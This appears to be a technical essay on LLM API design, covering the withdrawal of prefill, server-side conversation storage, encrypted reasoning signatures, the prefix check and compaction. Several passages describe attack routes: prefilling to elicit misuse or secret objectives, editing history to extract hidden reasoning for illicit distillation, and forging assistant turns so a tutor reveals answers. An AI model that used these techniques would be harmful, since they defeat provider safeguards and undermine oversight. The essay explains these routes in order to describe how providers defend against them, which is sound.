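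*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a way to check from outside whether a model has probably seen particular texts in training. This can help detect copyright violations, or test questions that leaked into the training data and inflated a model's score. The method needs prefill, which some providers have withdrawn, and the researchers list this as their first limitation. They also note that a model's outputs alone can't prove that a company trained on a particular text, so restoring prefill would not settle disputes about training data.

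Anthropic kept prefill for its own audits. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's AI auditor can still prefill part of a reply because this gives "some modest additional value" in getting Opus 4.6 to describe itself. For many of the measures, Anthropic tells the model that scores these sessions to disregard behaviour resulting from prefill, since customers can no longer misuse Opus 4.6 in this way.

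This is sensible for estimating misuse through the API. But the restriction is in Anthropic's software, so the scores don't show how the model would behave if someone stole its weights and ran it elsewhere. Outsiders can't measure that through the API either.

Anthropic still lets researchers write complete assistant turns earlier in the conversation, so they can repeat much of the work on whether a model continues sabotage that someone else began in its name. But they can't repeat the most successful interrogation about secret objectives, which relied on a prefilled reply.

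### Possible reasons for the removal

Anthropic says it withdrew prefill because "model intelligence and instruction following have advanced" far enough that most uses no longer need it. This explains why the company thought it could remove the feature, but not what it hoped to gain. The system card for Opus 4.6 notes the change without giving a reason. Any other motive has to be inferred, and the evidence for each possible one is mixed.

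Safety is a plausible motive, since Anthropic's scoring rules for Opus 4.6 treat the removal as closing a route to misuse. But the company kept serving Opus 4.5 with prefill after releasing Opus 4.6, and will have done so for nearly a year when Opus 4.5 retires. It may have considered the older model less dangerous, or it may not have wanted to break existing applications.

Anthropic may also have withdrawn prefill because it conflicts with reasoning, a problem that an earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, mentioned. The conflict became more important with Opus 4.6, which introduced adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason. But Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even when the developer has switched reasoning off, so this conflict can't be the only reason.

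Anthropic may also have dropped prefill to protect its models' reasoning. It does not return the raw reasoning of its Fable models, and it blocks some requests that try to extract it. A prefill that opened a reasoning section in the visible reply, like the one in the power-seeking scenario, could have been another way to get something similar to that raw reasoning. But Anthropic introduced the refusal category for extraction in June, four months after it dropped prefill, so the timing gives little support to this explanation.

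The timing fits the arrival of structured outputs better. Removing prefill was also the first of several restrictions on developers' direct control of generation. In April, Opus 4.7 began rejecting changes to the sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token, and in September, Fable 5.1 began rejecting forced tool calls. Anthropic seems to prefer that developers describe the result they want and leave the choice of tokens to its models and software. Having fewer such controls should also make its API easier to maintain.

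### OpenAI and the providers that kept prefill

OpenAI had no comparable feature to withdraw. Its chat API treats a final assistant message as a finished turn and starts a new one, so a partial answer such as "The answer is (" becomes part of the history. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* lists GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the newer Claude models as not supporting prefill.

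OpenAI's approach is easier for agent software to work with, because a history that ends with an assistant message doesn't cause an error. This may be why some frameworks had never checked for the problem before it appeared on Claude. Anthropic's error is more useful to a developer who wants a prefill, since it shows immediately that the feature is missing.

DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba still offer prefill in their APIs. They also publish weights for many of their models, so anyone can run those models and prefill them. Removing prefill from the APIs would therefore protect these companies less than it protects Anthropic, whose customers can use its models only through an API.

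### Whether removal was justified

The argument for removal is strongest for Anthropic's most capable models, because attackers who switch to open-weight models get weaker ones. Most developers also have a substitute that works at least as well, particularly for JSON. But removal does not stop attackers from writing complete assistant turns, and Opus 4.6 resisted those only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

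If Anthropic withdrew prefill to stop abuse, the main objection is that everyone lost the feature because a minority misused it. People who wanted to finish an interrupted story could no longer have the model continue from exactly where the text stopped, and researchers lost a way to check the company's claims about its models. Developers also had no notice period before the first new model rejected their prefills, but this complaint is weaker because they could stay on Opus 4.5 while they changed their code.

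Anthropic could restore much of what was lost by offering prefill to verified safety researchers, much as it already limits Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. This would also let outsiders test the prefilled behaviour that Anthropic leaves out of many of its audit scores.

The server could sign each interrupted reply and continue only text that Claude had written in the same conversation. A developer could then resume a story mid-sentence, but an attacker who wrote the first words of a harmful answer would have no valid signature for them. Anthropic already signs Claude's reasoning and, on its newest models, checks whether the preceding conversation has changed.

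## Who keeps the conversation between requests

In most of the cases so far, the developer's application has kept the conversation and sent the whole of it with every request. Such an API is stateless, because the model receives only what is in the current request. In a stateful API, the server stores the conversation, and the application sends the new message with an identifier for the earlier ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer some form of storage. Anthropic has also introduced an arrangement in which the application keeps the history but can't freely alter it.

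### Ten turns, sent and billed

Suppose the zoology tutor has 1,000 tokens of instructions, each student question is 100 tokens, and each answer is 400. Not counting reasoning tokens, the tenth request contains the instructions, ten questions and nine answers, or 5,600 tokens.

With s tokens of instructions, q tokens per question and a tokens per answer, an application that resends everything for n turns sends a total of

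n · s + q · n(n + 1)/2 + a · n(n − 1)/2 = 10,000 + 5,500 + 18,000 = 33,500

If the server stores both the instructions and the history, the application sends only

s + n · q = 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000

The first total grows quadratically with the number of turns, while the second grows linearly. The table assumes four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English text.

| Design | Tokens sent | Bytes sent | Input tokens the model processes |
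|---|---|---|---|
| Application resends everything | 33,500 | 134,000 | 33,500 |
| Server stores the history, application resends the instructions | 11,000 | 44,000 | 33,500 |
| Server stores both | 2,000 | 8,000 | 33,500 |

The second row applies to OpenAI's `instructions` parameter and Google's `system_instruction`, which cover one request at a time.

The last column doesn't change, because the server has to rebuild the whole sequence for the model no matter who stores the conversation. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input even if the application sends only an identifier. Cortaxiom (2026), a customer of Microsoft's Azure service, asked whether they could avoid paying again for a system prompt of about 19,000 tokens by storing it. A volunteer moderator replied that Azure puts the prompt back into the model's input and counts it on every request, so ten requests would include about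 190,000 tokens of system prompt.

The prompt cache does lower the bill. At the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, the tutor's 33,500 input tokens cost $0.134 without caching. With caching, the server writes 5,600 tokens to the cache and reads 27,900 from it:

5,600 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 27,900 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.028 + $0.006 = $0.034

The answers cost $0.08 either way. An application gets these savings as long as it only appends to its history. Google says continuing a stored conversation makes cache hits easier, but according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), the company clarified in July that automatic caching works in both modes.

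An ordinary connection can easily send 134 kilobytes of text, but images are much larger. Encoding a one-megabyte photo as text increases it to about 1.33 megabytes. If every question included such a photo, an application that resent everything would upload 73 megabytes over the ten turns, compared with 13 if it sent each photo once. Anthropic raised its request size limit from 32 to 128 megabytes on 28 October 2026. Developers can also upload an image once and refer to it afterwards, which avoids most of the traffic without requiring the provider to store the conversation.

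### OpenAI's threads, responses and conversations

OpenAI used to store conversations in its Assistants API. A thread held the messages, and a run produced the next reply in the background while the application repeatedly checked whether the run had finished. OpenAI shut this API down on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*.

OpenAI had originally aimed to close the Assistants API in the first half of 2026 and promised a guide that would let developers "preserve all their data", according to a passage quoted in *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, a discussion on its forum. It published code for copying old threads into the new system, but that code read the threads through the old API, so it stopped working when the API closed. Developers can now restore old conversations only from their own copies. In *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026),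 OpenWidget told customers a week beforehand that they would lose access to their assistant's chat history because it had decided not to support the replacement.

That replacement, the Responses API, offers two kinds of storage. In the first, the application sends `previous_response_id`, and the server follows the chain of earlier responses. OpenAI keeps each response for 30 days by default. The second is the Conversations API, where the application creates a conversation with its own identifier and can use it across sessions and devices. Threads held only messages, while conversations also hold tool calls and their results.

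The 30-day limit doesn't apply to conversations or to responses attached to them. A developer who adds a conversation identifier to a request therefore changes how long OpenAI keeps the data, perhaps without meaning to.

Setting `store` to false turns storage off. The application then has to send back everything the model produced, including its reasoning, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form. The application can't read this reasoning, but OpenAI's server can decrypt it for the model on the next request. Some models can use the reasoning from all earlier turns this way. Sending back only the visible text also loses information such as the `phase` field, which distinguishes an interim update from a final answer. OpenAI tells developers to check that they have preserved this field if GPT-5.5 confuses the two.

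Even an application that relies on stored responses should keep its own copy of the conversation. For example, if OpenAI's server can't find a response during a session over a persistent connection, the application has to start a new chain with the full history.

### Storage at Google and Anthropic

Google's Interactions API also links each request to the one before, through `previous_interaction_id`. Google keeps interactions for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. Developers can turn storage off by setting `store` to false, but then they can't continue from that interaction by its identifier or run it in the background. Only inputs and outputs carry over between requests, so the application must resend the system instruction, tool definitions and generation settings each time.

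The stored record includes the model's thoughts. An application that keeps the history itself must instead send back thought signatures, encrypted tokens that let Gemini resume its earlier reasoning. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google added a reference on these signatures to the Interactions documentation in June 2026.

Google's Interactions API was still in beta in June 2026, and during the beta Google recommended the older `generateContent` for stable applications. Agno's *Gemini Interactions* now describes the Interactions API as generally available. Google still supports `generateContent` but releases new agent features only in the Interactions API. API Evangelist (2026) warned in June that the more an application depends on state its developer doesn't hold, the more "the endpoint becomes the thing you are actually building on". OpenAI closed the Assistants API two months later, which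 illustrated the risk.

Anthropic's Messages API is stateless, but since 2 November 2026 Anthropic has offered message threads in beta. The server keeps the conversation and each later request contains only the new messages, which shortens uploads and the wait for the first token. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If the tutor's student takes a ten-minute break, the application has to send the full history again, so it still needs its own database.

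| Storage | How long the provider keeps the conversation | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, linked responses | 30 days by default | `store` set to false |
| OpenAI, Conversations API | No 30-day limit | Don't attach responses to a conversation |
| Google Interactions API | 55 days (paid) or 1 day (free) | `store` set to false |
| Anthropic message threads | Up to an hour after the last use | Off unless the developer requests it |

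### Reasoning that the application holds but can't read

Claude's reasoning arrives in a thinking block, which on the newest models looks like this by default:

```
{"type": "thinking",
 "thinking": "",
 "signature": "EosnCkYICxIM..."}
```

The `thinking` field can contain a summary of Claude's reasoning if the developer asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The application sends the block containing both fields back unchanged, and the server decrypts the signature to put the reasoning back into Claude's input. If the `thinking` field was empty, anything the developer writes there has no effect.

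Developers must return these blocks while Claude is working through a series of tool calls, and Anthropic recommends returning them afterwards too. Current models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in their input, and Anthropic charges for it like any other history. Haiku 4.5 keeps only the reasoning from the turn in progress.

This arrangement had a weakness because the server decrypted the reasoning for the model while the application controlled everything around it. In the support article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic explains that a user could get Claude to print its reasoning as ordinary text by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic says this technique is common in illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission, often collecting that output through thousands of fake accounts.

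### The prefix check

Anthropic solves this by tying each thinking block to what came before it. The system instructions, tool definitions and all earlier messages must be the same as when Claude produced the block. The server can check this without storing the conversation. For example, the encrypted signature could contain a short fingerprint of the preceding text, which the server would compare with the text in the new request.

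Suppose the student has asked the tutor two questions. Claude produced thinking block A before its first answer and block B before its second. The student now asks a third question, and the application changes something before sending the request:

| Change | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Update the time in the system instructions | Fails | Fails |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the first question | Fails | Fails |
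| Shorten the first answer | Passes | Fails |
| Reword the second question | Passes | Fails |
| Append a system message after the third question | Passes | Passes |

An edit affects only the blocks after it, so shortening the first answer leaves block A valid. Appending a message changes nothing before it, which gives developers a reason besides caching to announce a quiz in a mid-conversation system message instead of editing the `system` field.

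If a block fails, the default result is an error. Anthropic gives an example that starts with `messages.5.content.0`, which points to the first block of the sixth message, since the count starts at zero. It goes on to say that the block "is bound to a different conversation". Sending the same request again produces the same error. The developer can remove the block or, with a beta header, tell the server to do so:

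```
"thinking": {
  "type": "adaptive",
  "block_binding": {"prefix_mismatch_behavior": "drop_block"}}
```

The request then succeeds, but Claude answers without that reasoning. The response lists each removed block under `input_transformations`, with the reason `prefix_binding_mismatch`.

Anthropic recommends keeping the error if a mismatch could only come from a bug, and dropping blocks as a temporary measure while developers fix their code. The edit has already invalidated the cache from that point on, so the additional cost comes mainly from Claude repeating its reasoning. If an agent on Fable 5.2 repeated 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 100 requests, that would cost $8 at $40 per million output tokens. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, suggests that developers test a session with `drop_block`, logging the removed blocks and fixing the cause of each mismatch.

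The check doesn't stop anyone from adding a later message that asks Claude to repeat its reasoning. Anthropic relies on refusals and classifiers to handle such requests.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages:

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Error by default | No error by default |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Error by default | Error by default |

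Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation abuse there. With Fable 5.2, on 9 November, it extended the check to every account. The earlier distinction between old and new accounts can still mislead developers. A developer with a 2025 account could test an agent on Opus 5.5 without seeing any errors, then sell it to a customer who opened an account in September and gets an error on the second question. Anthropic says the developer can reproduce the problem by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `error`.

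### Switching models and accounts

A thinking block also works only with certain models. Some common switches on Anthropic's own API turn out as follows:

| Switch | Can the new model use the earlier reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 | No |
| Fable 5.2 to Fable 5.1 | No |

Reasoning can generally move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. Anthropic says it restricts transfers to less capable models because they have weaker safeguards. A block that the new model can't use never causes an error. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* explains that the server leaves the block out and doesn't charge for it. Since the application still has the block, Fable 5.2 can use it again when the conversation returns to that model. Developers should therefore keep thinking blocks when they switch models.

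Some switches between models are automatic. If Fable 5.2 refuses a request and the application has set up a fallback, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 takes over without Fable's reasoning.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account, such as another one in the same organisation. The server silently drops blocks from any other account. Anthropic says this protects people whose transcripts leak, because reasoning can contain private information that nobody can see in the encrypted block. It says the restriction also prevents distillers from moving collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

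### Privacy and deletion

A provider may keep conversations even if its API is stateless. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and rejects requests from organisations that haven't enabled it, unless it has expressly authorised an exception. The tutor's developer could resend the whole history with every request and still leave a month of conversations on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI keeps a stored response for the same period by default. Organisations that need zero retention can use Opus 5.5 under an existing agreement.

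Developers also need to keep a record of the identifiers of stored conversations. In Google's API, they can delete an interaction only if they know its identifier. When OpenAI launched the Conversations API, a developer complained in *New*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the API had no method for listing stored conversations. If a student asks the tutor's developer to delete their data, the application needs to have saved every identifier for that student's conversations.

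Deleting something from a history held by the application is harder when the history includes encrypted reasoning. Suppose the student typed their home address into the second question. The developer can remove it from the message, but Claude may have repeated it in its reasoning, where the developer can't search for it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove every thinking block after the first place where a secret or personal detail appears.

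### Debugging and changing providers

Storage by the provider makes some debugging easier. Developers can look up responses in OpenAI's dashboard, and Google stores each interaction as a sequence of labelled steps, so a developer can see which tool the model called before it gave a wrong answer. Without this storage, the application has to keep its own logs, but these contain the exact request, so the developer can resend it with one message removed to find out what caused a mistake.

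Encrypted reasoning complicates such tests. If the developer removes an early message, the later thinking blocks fail the prefix check, and their absence alone may change Claude's behavior. For a fair comparison, the developer should drop the same blocks from the unchanged version too. The server also drops the reasoning, without an error, when the developer replays a customer's conversation in an unlinked test account.

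An application that holds its history can move the text and tool calls, but not encrypted reasoning, to another provider, though it may have to convert the format. Claude accepts turns from another provider's model as text and tool calls at the end of the history, and Claude's own earlier reasoning stays valid.

Even moving a conversation between platforms that offer the same model can fail. Claude's signatures are supposed to work across Anthropic's API, Amazon and Google Cloud, apart from the account restrictions. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that requests began to fail on 23 January 2026 because of invalid signatures, and that Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between the three platforms. Anthropic fixed the problem the same day, but responses that one platform had produced during the incident could still cause errors on another, because customers' conversation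 histories now contained the faulty signatures.

### Summarising long histories

A long conversation eventually fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Applications avoid this through compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Compaction edits the history, and Anthropic believes it is probably the most common reason developers have to change their code for the prefix check.

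Suppose an application summarises the first fifteen turns of a twenty-turn conversation and keeps the last five word for word. Claude produced the thinking blocks in those five turns with the full text of the first fifteen in context, so they all fail the check once a summary replaces that text. If the application sends only the summary and a new user message, the request contains no old thinking blocks that could fail.

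Anthropic's compaction on demand, which is in beta, lets an application summarize older turns and keep recent ones. The application requests a summary, which the server returns in a signed block, and then replaces the turns it covers with that block. Under certain conditions, the thinking in the remaining turns stays valid. The server can generate the summary while the agent continues to work. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends compaction on demand for applications that can't pause or must keep recent reasoning.

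In an older version, Claude writes a summary during an ordinary request once the input exceeds a threshold set by the developer. The application can keep sending its full history because the server ignores everything before the summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the server can also clear old tool results or reasoning without summarising them.

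OpenAI compacts automatically at a threshold too, whether or not it stores the conversation. Its summary is an encrypted item that developers can't read. If the tutor acts after compaction as though the quiz were still running, the developer can't check whether the summary left out that it had ended. The encrypted summary also ties the conversation to OpenAI. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the institute's Inspect software, calls the result of such built-in methods a "provider-specific representation". If the application writes its own summary, developers can read it and use it with any model, though on Claude the reasoning in the turns that follow may be lost.

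Compacting a cached conversation saves money slowly. Suppose an application has a cached conversation of 150,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 and replaces all but the last 20,000 with a 3,000-token summary. Writing the summary costs $0.12, and caching the new history costs $0.23. Each later request then reads 127,000 fewer tokens from the cache, which saves about $0.025, so the application needs about 14 more requests to recover the $0.35. At these prices, the better reasons to compact are to fit the context window or to help a model that is missing important details.

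### Editing and inventing past turns

Developers can still invent parts of a conversation when it is stored on a server. OpenAI lets them create a conversation from items they supply, and OpenAI's migration code used this to insert assistant messages from old threads. Developers can also return to an earlier response and continue from there, which discards the later turns. But to change one sentence in the middle of a chain of responses, they have to send a corrected history.

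Claude still accepts synthetic assistant turns, even on Fable 5.2. A turn that a developer wrote has no thinking block to check. Outside a series of tool calls, developers can also remove all the earlier thinking and edit the history freely. The prefix check therefore only stops developers from changing earlier turns while keeping the reasoning that followed them.

This affects the safety tests in which researchers write the beginning of an act of sabotage into a model's history. They can invent the whole history, or add an invented turn to the end of a real session, which keeps the earlier reasoning. If they insert the sabotage in the middle of a real session, they lose Claude's later reasoning. Another laboratory that repeats the test on Fable 5.2 from its own account also loses the reasoning in the original transcripts, so its results may differ even though the visible text is identical.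 The absence of this reasoning might also help the model recognise that someone has tampered with the conversation.

Users may also be able to rewrite the history. If the tutoring application keeps it in the student's browser and forwards whatever the browser returns, the student can insert an assistant message in which the tutor agrees to reveal the answers. The prefix check doesn't prevent this, because the student can also delete the thinking blocks. The developer can prevent it by keeping the history in the application's own database, or by using a stored conversation and checking that its identifier belongs to the logged-in student.
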